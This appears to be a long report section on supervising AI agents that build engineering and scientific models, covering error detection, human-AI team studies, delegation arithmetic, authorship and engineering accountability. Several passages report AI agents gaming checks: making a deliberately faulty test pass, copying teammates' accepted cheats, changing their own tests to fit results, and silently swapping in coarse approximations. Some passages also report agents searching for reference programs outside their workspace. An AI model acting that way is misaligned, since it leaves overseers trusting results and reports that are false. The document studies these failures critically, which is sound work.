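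Recent models may be better reviewers than these figures suggest. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors language models find in studies of public policy. The first reasoning models had found about 30% of them eighteen months earlier. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

The 99% applies only to papers with a single error of a kind the researchers had defined in advance. Models found a smaller share when a paper contained several errors, and their stated confidence was too unreliable for people to use in deciding when to skip the review. A detection rate also does not account for false alarms. Errors in simulations can be harder to catch, because a silent error, like the caprock permeability in the Stanford tests, may be a reasonable value that is wrong only for the site being modelled.

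### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with programming problems. Each problem had one test with a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. The equivalent in modelling would be tuning a simulation to match a mistyped reference value.

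Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Reviewing the code did not stop the cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, almost all of them marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) also cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat shows other agents both what the team tolerates and a method that works. Rejecting the cheat makes it look less tolerated, but agents can still copy the method.

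Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. When they continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new agent removed most of the effect.

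Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been accepted.

Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, because another group found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates in a real modelling team could be much lower.

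Still, modelling agents have opportunities to cheat and are sometimes inclined to. In preliminary runs of the finite element study, some agents looked for the reference programs outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues had to isolate the harness. AutoScientists gives all its agents a shared log of programs and scores, which makes good ideas easy to reuse but would also make it easy to reuse a cheat.

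Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. The coder and tester pair already comes close to this, because the coder learns the names of failed tests but never sees their contents. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested that.

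## Whether a person and an agent together do better than either alone

Agents that review each other tend to share mistakes, so adding a person to the team is worthwhile if they make different ones. But involving a person takes time, and they can overrule a correct result. Researchers call a team complementary if it does better than either member alone. Suppose an engineer alone finds 70% of the faults in a set of models and an agent alone finds 80%. If they find 75% together, the engineer has done better with the agent's help, which is called augmentation, but the agent alone would have found more. The team is complementary only if it finds more than 80%.

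Schwartz's 50 to 60 hours of supervision would pass this test on speed, but only for one project and by his own estimate.

### What experiments on teams have found

Most of the early evidence predates agents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. Teams averaged 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

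Teams did worst on decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options (g = −0.27). The average was +0.19 on creation tasks, which involved open-ended work such as writing. That average is based on 34 of the 370 measured effects and could easily be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Which member was better alone mattered even more. On average, the team beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the team 90%.

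In over 95% of the systems reviewed, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. If so, letting an engineer make the final decision will help less as agents improve, unless the engineer has evidence the agent lacks, such as a measurement.

A later review by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers on generative AI only and found much the same pattern. Teams scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without the outliers, so it doesn't show that teams have got worse. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across very different studies.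 AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The review included only peer-reviewed work, which leaves out most studies of the newest agents.

Some teams of people and AI do better than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Working with AI does not always improve open-ended work, however. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), expert reviewers did not rate research proposals written with AI significantly higher than those researchers wrote with each other.

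### A conference and a controlled experiment

Bisht and colleagues argue against autonomous discovery by citing what they call a controlled study, in which quality was highest when people and AI collaborated and declined under full automation. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the source they cite, is a tally of papers submitted to a conference, not a controlled study.

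The conference, held online in October 2025, required an AI system as first author. The human authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing. Three language models scored the 253 complete submissions. Human experts also reviewed the 79 highest-scoring ones, and the organisers accepted 48.

Papers with at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. This implies that about 7 of 59 such papers (12%) were accepted, compared with about 21% of the others. With so few papers, that gap could be due to chance. Papers in which AI did at least half the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, so heavy use of AI made almost no difference to acceptance.

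The authors also chose their own level of automation. Those who automated everything may have thought less about the question or had less experience. There were no human-led papers for comparison, and the language models that made the first selection differed greatly in how strictly they scored. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23 out of 6, and GPT-5 gave 2.30.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this question, though with much older models. The experiment assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper using the original data and code, find errors in the code, and propose two further tests of the conclusions. Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT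 as they liked. Members of AI-led teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to do everything through ChatGPT.

| Result | People only | People assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

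Full automation did worst, as Bisht and colleagues would expect, but teams using ChatGPT did not outperform teams without it. They found fewer than half as many major errors, a statistically significant difference. The difference in minor errors was not significant.

Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window rather than a modern agent. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system reproduced a 1996 paper about as well as a human team that had spent roughly 45 hours on it. The missed major errors are more worrying for supervisors, because searching unfamiliar analysis code for mistakes is a large part of their job. A newer model that finds more errors itself might reverse that result, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

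### Adding approval steps and fixed code

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without human control. In each of 200 runs, a team of agents worked from research question to draft paper using a health or population dataset. In half the runs, the agents did everything. In the other half, deterministic code prepared the data and calculated the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the automated runs and 16% of the controlled ones.

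Another 80 runs tested the two kinds of control separately and together. The failure rate was 70% with neither, 45% with human approval alone, 35% with fixed code alone and 20% with both. Each rate comes from 20 runs, so fixed code alone had only two fewer failures than human approval alone.

The 16% makes the controlled version look better than it was. If the researcher refused to approve a paper because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success, since no false claim would have been published. By a separate measure, 35% of the controlled runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect. The reviewers were not supposed to know which version they were judging, but a refusal could have revealed it, since only the controlled version could end in one. The study shows that control makes agents safer, but nobody did the same research without AI, so it doesn't show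 that a person and an agent together do better than either alone.

Zhu and colleagues also derive how a supervisor should divide their attention between approving a particular step and watching over the whole project. In their model, the share that should go to the approval is

share = ln(c × n × k ÷ m) ÷ k

where n is the number of candidate results the agent produces at that step, k and m are the effectiveness of attention spent on the approval and on general oversight, and c is larger when the candidates are of similar quality. With c = 2, k = 3 and m = 2, the share rises from 37% for one candidate to 90% for five. If c × n × k is no larger than m, the step needs no approval at all. The experiment measured none of these quantities, and the result depends on an assumed formula for how extra candidates add to the burden of coordination. It does suggest that an agent that tries a dozen models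 needs more checking at the point where it picks one.

### Evaluating the person and the agent as one system

Few studies of modelling agents measure the person, the agent and the team on the same task. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* that studies should measure all three. Most of the systems they reviewed let people set the goal and judge the output but involve them little in the steps between. Tests of such systems provide little evidence of how well a scientist could work with them.

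They describe a team's value with a deliberately simple formula:

value = collaboration advantage − collaboration cost

The advantage is how far the team outperforms its better member, so it is positive only if the team is complementary. Working together also requires messages, coordination and the mental effort of following what the agent does. If the engineer finds 70% of the faults, the agent 80% and the team 85%, the advantage is 5 percentage points. Someone then has to decide how many hours of an engineer's time those 5 points justify.

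Emami and colleagues expect teams to be most useful in open-ended work, where an expert can quickly judge an unfamiliar result. Involving a person is probably not worthwhile where software can verify the output. This fits AgenticSciML, whose agents needed little help once they had a reliable score.

A full evaluation would compare the team with people alone and agents alone. The main objection is that such studies are expensive and hard to repeat, and may cost more than the team gains. Emami and colleagues therefore recommend starting with transcripts, surveys and cheaper measures:

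- **Review time:** a language model estimates the burden on the reviewer from how clear the agent's questions are and how long and rambling its output is.
- **Intervention density:** software measures how much the person changed the agent's work before accepting it.
- **Simulated oracle synergy:** a stronger language model plays the expert, to test how well the agent uses criticism.

Measuring how much a person changes an agent's work, or testing the agent with simulated experts, can mislead. A person who changes very little may have received excellent work or may not have read it, and a simulated expert may miss the same errors as the agent. Both measures are better for comparing versions of a system than for deciding whether real experts should use it.

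Emami and colleagues also tested whether an agent based on GPT-5-mini would ask for help at the right times. When encouraged to seek feedback, it asked one question in total across ten research tasks. When instructed to ask before every action, it asked 92, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 when it had no option to ask. Every reply was an automatic prompt to continue, so the test measured the harm from asking but not the benefit of a good answer.

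In one of their case studies, which is closer to modelling work, an expert and GPT-5 built a simplified model of how burning spreads through fusion fuel. GPT-5 drafted the equations and helped turn them into a simulation. The expert tuned the physical conditions and rejected GPT-5's attempts to silently replace full numerical solutions with coarse approximations. The expert valued the resulting theory more than the time saved. A test of GPT-5 alone would not have captured the expert's corrections or the theory that came out of the exchange.

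Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept every message between one scientist and a team of agents during more than 50 hours of experiments. In the three sessions, 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. The participants included agents as well as the scientist, and nobody ran the experiments without the scientist, so the figure describes how the team worked but does not measure how much the scientist added.

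### Why supervisors stop noticing

The main danger with a capable agent is over-reliance, or accepting its output without looking for other evidence. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why asking people to watch a machine is a poor safeguard. Designers automate a job because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The person must also take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest, with skills weakened by lack of practice.

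Bainbridge added that if a machine makes decisions faster than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Supervisors of modelling agents are often in this position. Unlike a plant operator, they can stop and reread the work, but they have less reason to do so as the agent improves.

Suppose an agent makes a serious silent error in one model out of 20, and the supervisor catches a third of such errors. In every 60 models reviewed, the supervisor will, on average, catch one error and miss two. Most people would conclude long before the sixtieth model that the reviews were unnecessary.

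It is realistic to assume that people who read a finished report will catch a third of its errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. Those trials used ordinary manuscripts, and an agent's output is harder to review because there is more of it. In the small pilot described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), the AI tools produced material faster than the team could evaluate it together. Team members also worked in private sessions with their own tools, which made it harder for colleagues to understand what they had done.

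The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment may have missed errors because they relied too much on the AI, or because they lost time writing prompts. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether AI reviewers could find them. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how much work a person would have to do to use the results.

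### A rule for deciding what to delegate

Delegation pays when the time to supervise the agent plus the expected cost of its undetected errors is less than the time to do the work plus the expected cost of undetected human errors. In symbols,

S + a(1 − d)C < W + hC

*S* is the supervision time, including any time spent sending work back, and *W* is the time to do the work by hand. The agent makes a serious error with probability *a*, and the supervisor catches a share *d* of those errors. The probability that a serious error remains in the person's own finished work is *h*, and *C* is the loss from an undetected error, converted into hours.

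The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. The first case is a routine study of how a bracket's deflection varies with its thickness, and the second is a calculation of whether a lifting beam is safe.

| Quantity | Parameter study | Safety calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the work by hand (W) | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| Time to supervise the agent (S) | 3 hours | 12 hours |
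| Chance of a serious agent error (a) | 20% | 20% |
| Share the supervisor catches (d) | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of an undetected human error (h) | 4% | 2% |
| Cost of an undetected error (C) | 40 hours | 5,000 hours |
| **Total if delegated** | 3 + 4 = **7 hours** | 12 + 250 = **262 hours** |
| **Total if done by hand** | 16 + 1.6 = **17.6 hours** | 40 + 100 = **140 hours** |

The engineer should delegate the parameter study and do the safety calculation by hand, even though the agent saves more working time on the safety calculation and the supervisor checks it more carefully. Delegating the safety calculation would be worthwhile only if the supervisor caught more than about 87% of the agent's serious errors. The supervisor is unlikely to catch that many by reading the report, so the engineer would need fixed checks or an independent reference.

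A better agent could also change the answer. If it made serious errors only 5% of the time and the supervisor still caught 75% of them, the total for delegation would be about 75 hours. But if the supervisor became complacent and caught only 25%, the total would rise to about 200 hours, and doing the work by hand would be better again. An organisation that gets a better agent should therefore measure what share of errors its supervisors catch, for example by planting errors, before it cuts the time they spend checking.

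Error rates are the hardest numbers to obtain, especially for a new kind of problem. Converting harm into hours is also questionable when an error could injure someone. The rule still helps show which assumption a decision depends on.

It also leaves out a third option, in which the engineer does the safety calculation and the agent independently builds a second model. Suppose comparing the two takes 12 hours and exposes half of the engineer's remaining errors. The total is then 40 + 12 + 50 = 102 hours, less than either option in the table. As with the cantilever's hand calculation, this works only if the agent starts from the original request.

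## Who answers for a model that an agent built

Someone has to sign the safety calculation for a beam, no matter who does it. If the beam later breaks, investigators will ask who built the model, who decided it was good enough, and who has to answer for the failure. In the past, one engineer often had all three roles, but now they can be split among different parties. Wilke's agents built the bracket model and other agents approved it, but a registered engineer had to sign the report. In the Stanford carbon dioxide study, a language model wrote part of each input file and fixed code decided whether to accept the simulation.

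The four views on delegation disagree mostly about who should build a model and who should accept it. There is much less dispute that a person should answer for it, since neither an agent nor a checking program can compensate an injured user or lose a licence. It is harder to ensure that this person had a real say over the work.

### Why journals do not accept agents as authors

Scientific publishing has the clearest rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. The human authors are responsible for all of it, including any part a tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list AI as an author and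 to disclose which tool they used and why.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend these rules now that agents can do most of a research project. They argue that a party is morally responsible for something only if it helped to cause it, is capable of acting on moral principles, and had a duty in the matter. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage but can't yet act on moral principles. The parent can, and had a duty to watch the child, so the parent answers for the plate. Similarly, an agent that wrongly models the tip of a cantilever as fixed has caused the error, but the engineer who was supposed to supervise the agent has to answer for the error.

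The claim that agents cannot act on moral principles is the most disputable step. Resnik and colleagues argue that doing so requires understanding one's duty and having an inner motivation to do it, and they find too little evidence that current systems have either. They accept that this conclusion is controversial and could change. But journals have a practical reason for the rule that doesn't depend on the philosophy. If another group cannot reproduce a simulation two years later, the AI company may have retired the model that did the work, and the editor will still need someone to explain the simulation, correct the paper if necessary and face an investigation if there was misconduct.

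Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI cannot answer for a paper but points out that many human co-authors can't either. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, every author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. In a large medical study, a data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to vouch for the analysis. Levy adds that some scientific models have grown over so many years that nobody can answer for the whole model.

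Levy sees three ways to bring authorship rules and practice into line. Journals could drop the accountability requirement, in which case AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would exclude many people as well as AI and leave some papers with no author. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI.

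If each author answers only for their own part of the work, no one answers for the part an agent did. Resnik and colleagues would hold whoever used the agent responsible for what it produced. If an agent would otherwise do so much that no person qualifies as an author, they would have people contribute more from the start instead of listing the agent as an author. They consider auditing the data or reproducing the results at the end a poor substitute for that involvement.

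This answer fits Pennock's earlier argument in *AI and Responsible Authorship* that authorship is less a matter of writing the text than of authorising the paper as a fair account of the evidence. On this view, an agent can do nearly all the work without becoming an author, and someone who only lends their name isn't much of an author either.

### What the human authors owe

Resnik and colleagues say that scientists who use agents should oversee them, disclose what the agents did, and remain accountable for the research after publication.

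They suggest overseeing the agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism, with a person substantially involved in the important decisions. They expect the objection that this defeats the purpose of an agent that can work alone. They reply that speed should not come at the expense of rigour, at least this early, though they can imagine some routine work becoming highly automated.

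Disclosure should identify the system and its version and state what it contributed, for example whether it designed the experiments or only ran them. The statement "we used Claude for the simulations" leaves out whether the agent chose the boundary conditions or only entered them. Readers need that information to decide where to look for silent errors.

Accountability after publication includes answering other scientists' questions, sharing code and data, correcting or retracting the paper, and responding to accusations of misconduct. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. They admit that such a case against a scientist would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from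 negligence. A supervisor who read an agent's report but not its input files might be considered either negligent or reckless.

### What scientists want to check

Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Many were happy to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. They hoped this would give them more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

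The researchers wanted to verify much more than the final answer. Several compared AI summaries with the original publications because they worried about subtle mistakes in confidently worded answers and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and which files it opened. Ai2 groups these concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A correct result can still be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent reached it, or if the agent read confidential data without permission.

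The interviewees also wanted people to keep making the scientific judgements, and Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them. An early-career biologist was limiting their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from it.

No single boundary would suit all these people, because what can go wrong depends on the work. An agent that runs part of a laboratory protocol has to stay within temperature limits and handle toxic materials safely. With data about human participants, the main danger may be a breach of privacy, even if the analysis is perfect. The biologist's boundary also depends on career stage and might reasonably move in a few years. The 17 interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys,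 so the interviews show the range of concerns better than how common each one is. Ai2 also develops AI tools for scientists and plans to turn the concerns into tests for agents, such as checking whether a coding agent opens files it has no permission to use.

### The engineer's signature

Engineers have a stricter rule than authors. US states license engineers and require a licensed engineer to sign and seal certain work, such as the structural plans for many buildings. That engineer must be in "responsible charge" of the work, which usually means direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics also forbids engineers to sign plans prepared without their direction and control.

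This makes it doubtful that a licensed engineer could seal an agent's finished report after only reading it. Even a careful review does not amount to directing the work behind the report. To be in charge of the bracket analysis, for example, the engineer would probably have to set the load, the supports and the acceptance criteria, or at least approve them before the agent relied on them. The engineer would also need enough time and authority to reject the result.

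The society's Board of Ethical Review has considered a hypothetical case in which an engineer used AI software to generate design documents and reviewed them only at a high level. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected to the engineer's failure to stay in responsible charge, not to the software itself.

Mechanical engineers who discussed AI at a Brazilian engineering congress in 2025 reached a similar position. Cunha and colleagues, who wrote up the discussion, call accountability and traceability non-negotiable because engineering decisions have physical consequences. They want engineers to use AI as a tool subject to their own judgement, and say that accurate predictions alone don't justify deploying it.

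Responsible charge does not cover all engineering, however. Most US states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so a knee implant normally carries no engineer's seal, and the manufacturer has to convince a regulator instead.

### More checking where more depends on the model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in November 2023 on how manufacturers should show that a simulation is credible. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explains the steps in the agency's webinar on the guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024).

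The manufacturer begins with a precise question about the real device. "Is it safe?" is too broad, but "does it resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" will do. The manufacturer then states the context of use, meaning what the model contributes to the answer and what other evidence there will be. The risk of relying on the model depends on two things:

- **Model influence** is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, such as laboratory tests.
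- **Decision consequence** is the harm that a wrong decision could do, taking into account how likely and how severe it is.

The manufacturer combines the two into a level of model risk, which it uses to justify how rigorous the checks will be. To validate a model against laboratory tests, for instance, it might test one sample if the risk is low, several if it is medium, and a statistically meaningful number if it is high.

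The same model can need very different amounts of checking, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has three designs for a tibial tray, the plate at the top of the shin bone that supports an artificial knee. Their peak stresses are really 500, 600 and 700 megapascals, but the metal can bear only 400 indefinitely, so all three would eventually crack. An agent builds the company's finite element model with one support too many, which halves the calculated stresses to 250, 300 and 350.

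During early screening, the company is only choosing which design to send to the laboratory. The faulty model still ranks the best of the three first, because halving the stresses doesn't change their order. The tray then cracks on the test rig, and the company has lost a few weeks. If the company later uses the same model for final approval, in place of the laboratory test, all three designs pass comfortably, and the first sign of the error may be a broken implant in a patient.

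| | Early screening | Final approval |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which design should the laboratory test? | Will this tray survive years of walking? |
| Other evidence | Laboratory test of the chosen design | None |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Harm from a wrong decision | Lost time, or a good design discarded | Injury and repeat surgery |
| Reasonable checks | Fixed physics and fidelity checks, plus one hand calculation | The same checks, plus a mesh study of the peak stress, an expert's review of the input file, and tests on enough real trays to measure how much they vary |

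Other uses fall between these two. ASME's *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) applies the standard to a model that identifies which size of tibial tray is most likely to fail, so that the laboratory can test that one. The model's choice matters even though a physical test follows, because if it identifies the wrong size, the laboratory will test a stronger tray and the weakest will reach patients untested.

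A company that validates a model for screening can't call it "validated" when applying for approval. It has to state the new context of use and assess the risk again. Agents make this easier to forget, because extending an old model to a new purpose may take only one more prompt.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers plan their checks in advance, explain why these would be sufficient, and ask the agency for feedback before carrying them out. This is a useful precaution with agents, because some agents in the finite element study changed their tests to fit their results.

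The guidance does not set a required level of evidence for each kind of submission, so the manufacturer and the agency still have to agree on one. It applies to models based on physical principles and excludes standalone machine learning. It covers a finite element model even if an agent built it, but has no separate procedure for assessing the agent. In a January 2025 draft, FDA proposed a similar approach for AI models that support decisions about drugs. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) says the draft would have companies establish the credibility of an AI model's output for a particular context of use, according to the risk. Neither document deals specifically with an agent that builds a physical model, where a mistake may come from the agent or from the physics.

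### A record of who decided what

Whichever rule applies, an investigator must be able to find out who made a decision. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, treats finding out what happened and who was responsible as connected problems, because agents can make thousands of decisions with no person involved. A finished report will mention only a few of them.

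Luthra and colleagues, whose agents worked with one scientist at an X-ray facility, have shown how to reconstruct many of the others. Their agents mapped how tiny rods line up in thin films. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for specialised agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The system kept every message and the agents' edits to the code. After the experiments, an auditing agent worked through this record:

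1. It labelled each message by its purpose, for example as an idea, a decision or an error correction, without seeing who had sent it.
2. It listed the separate contributions within the messages. If only one of two independent readings found a contribution, two of three further checks had to confirm it.
3. It linked decisions to the ideas and evidence behind them, and corrections to the original mistakes. Again, two of three checks had to agree.
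4. It connected decisions to the resulting changes in the code, and those changes to the findings they produced.

In one case, the instrument was supposed to allow measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent wrongly confirmed that this setting was in place. The error produced no warning. The scientist noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialised agent then corrected the code. The record shows who confirmed the setting, who caught the error and who fixed it, as well as the scientist's own mistakes, such as giving the agents the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

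The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the recorded decisions on ideas, while the lead agent made more than half. Of the decisions about ideas proposed by another participant, the scientist made 51–55%. Counting words would therefore badly understate the scientist's role. But the lead agent also made many decisions without the scientist, who would still have to answer for them in a published paper.

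The audit is more useful as a description of the team than as evidence against any one member. Claude Opus 5.5 did the labelling. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% of the chains they checked, and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. An investigator would have to read the original messages to decide who was to blame for a particular error. The results also come from one scientist at one instrument.

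A modelling project could keep a much shorter record of the choices that could change its conclusion, such as a support, a load or an acceptance criterion. The record would list who proposed each choice, who approved it and on what evidence. The team should write this down at the time, because the reasons are hard to recover later. Luthra and colleagues cite a microscopy study in which instrument logs alone did not fully show why people had made their decisions. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent an identification number, like a microscope's serial number, so that scientists can trace recurring errors to a particular system. However, frequent updates would make it hard to say when a system has become a different one.

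### Blame without control

The scientist at the X-ray facility knew the field and could watch live plots. Many people who approve an agent's work will have neither advantage, and they may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

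One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, and much of the blame later fell on them. A reviewer can similarly read too much into a passed mass balance check.

The objection applies to the duties Resnik and colleagues propose. They sympathize with it, noting that institutions don't usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But an agent, unlike a student, can't take the blame, so excusing the scientist would leave nobody responsible. They consider this "responsibility gap" morally indefensible.

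Their reply explains why someone must answer, but not why it should always be the person who signed. Answering for a result is different from being at fault. The author of a paper with a silent error can correct it and help others find out what went wrong, even if no reasonable check would have caught the error. Those duties come with authorship, but punishment should require something more, such as a check the author could have made and didn't.

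A second reply is responsible charge, which requires an engineer to have control of the work before signing it. An engineer without the time or access to direct the work should refuse to seal it. This protects the public if the engineer is free to refuse, but an employee whose manager has promised the report by Friday may not feel free. The manager then bears a good part of the responsibility. Supervisors also tend to grow less attentive as an agent improves, so a company that relies on one tired reviewer can't reasonably blame a missed error on that reviewer alone.

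Institutions could also have people with the right training do the checking. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* describes an essay that warns of a responsibility gap and suggests new roles such as AI-validation specialists. This would help if the specialists could inspect the files and stop a project, but without that power they would only take the blame for errors they could not prevent.

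Giving agents legal status would probably make matters worse. Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell or use agents to want to avoid liability, which could create pressure to make the agents themselves legally responsible. Unlike a corporation, which can pay damages from what it owns, an agent that owned nothing could not compensate anyone, and the company that sold it could escape liability.

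Records can help assign blame fairly, but a log that contains only "approved, 16:42" is more likely to be used against the reviewer than to show what went wrong. The log should also record which files the reviewer could open, which checks had run, and how much time the reviewer had.

With that information, an investigator can ask whether this person could realistically have caught this error. An engineer who seals the cantilever analysis without looking at the list of supports could have caught the error, since the list is short and the request names only the wall. But the caprock error in the Stanford tests had passed the physics checks, and a reviewer who received only the report could not have noticed it. The fault would then lie mostly with whoever decided that a report was enough. A company that puts a newcomer in charge of an unfamiliar simulator should also expect to answer for that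 choice, since silent errors there are especially hard for newcomers to spot.
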